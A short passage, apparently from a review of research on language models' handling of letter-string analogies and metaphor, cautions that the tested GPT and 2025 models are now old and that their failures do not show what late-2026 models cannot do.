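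All of these results come from models that are now old. The GPT models in the dispute over letter puzzles date from 2022 to early 2024, and the newest model that Pissani and colleagues tested came out in 2025. Donvito and Lieto knew of no systematic assessment of newer systems, such as GPT-5.2, on analogy and metaphor. The failures are evidence about how the tested models worked, but they don't establish what the best models of late 2026 can't do.
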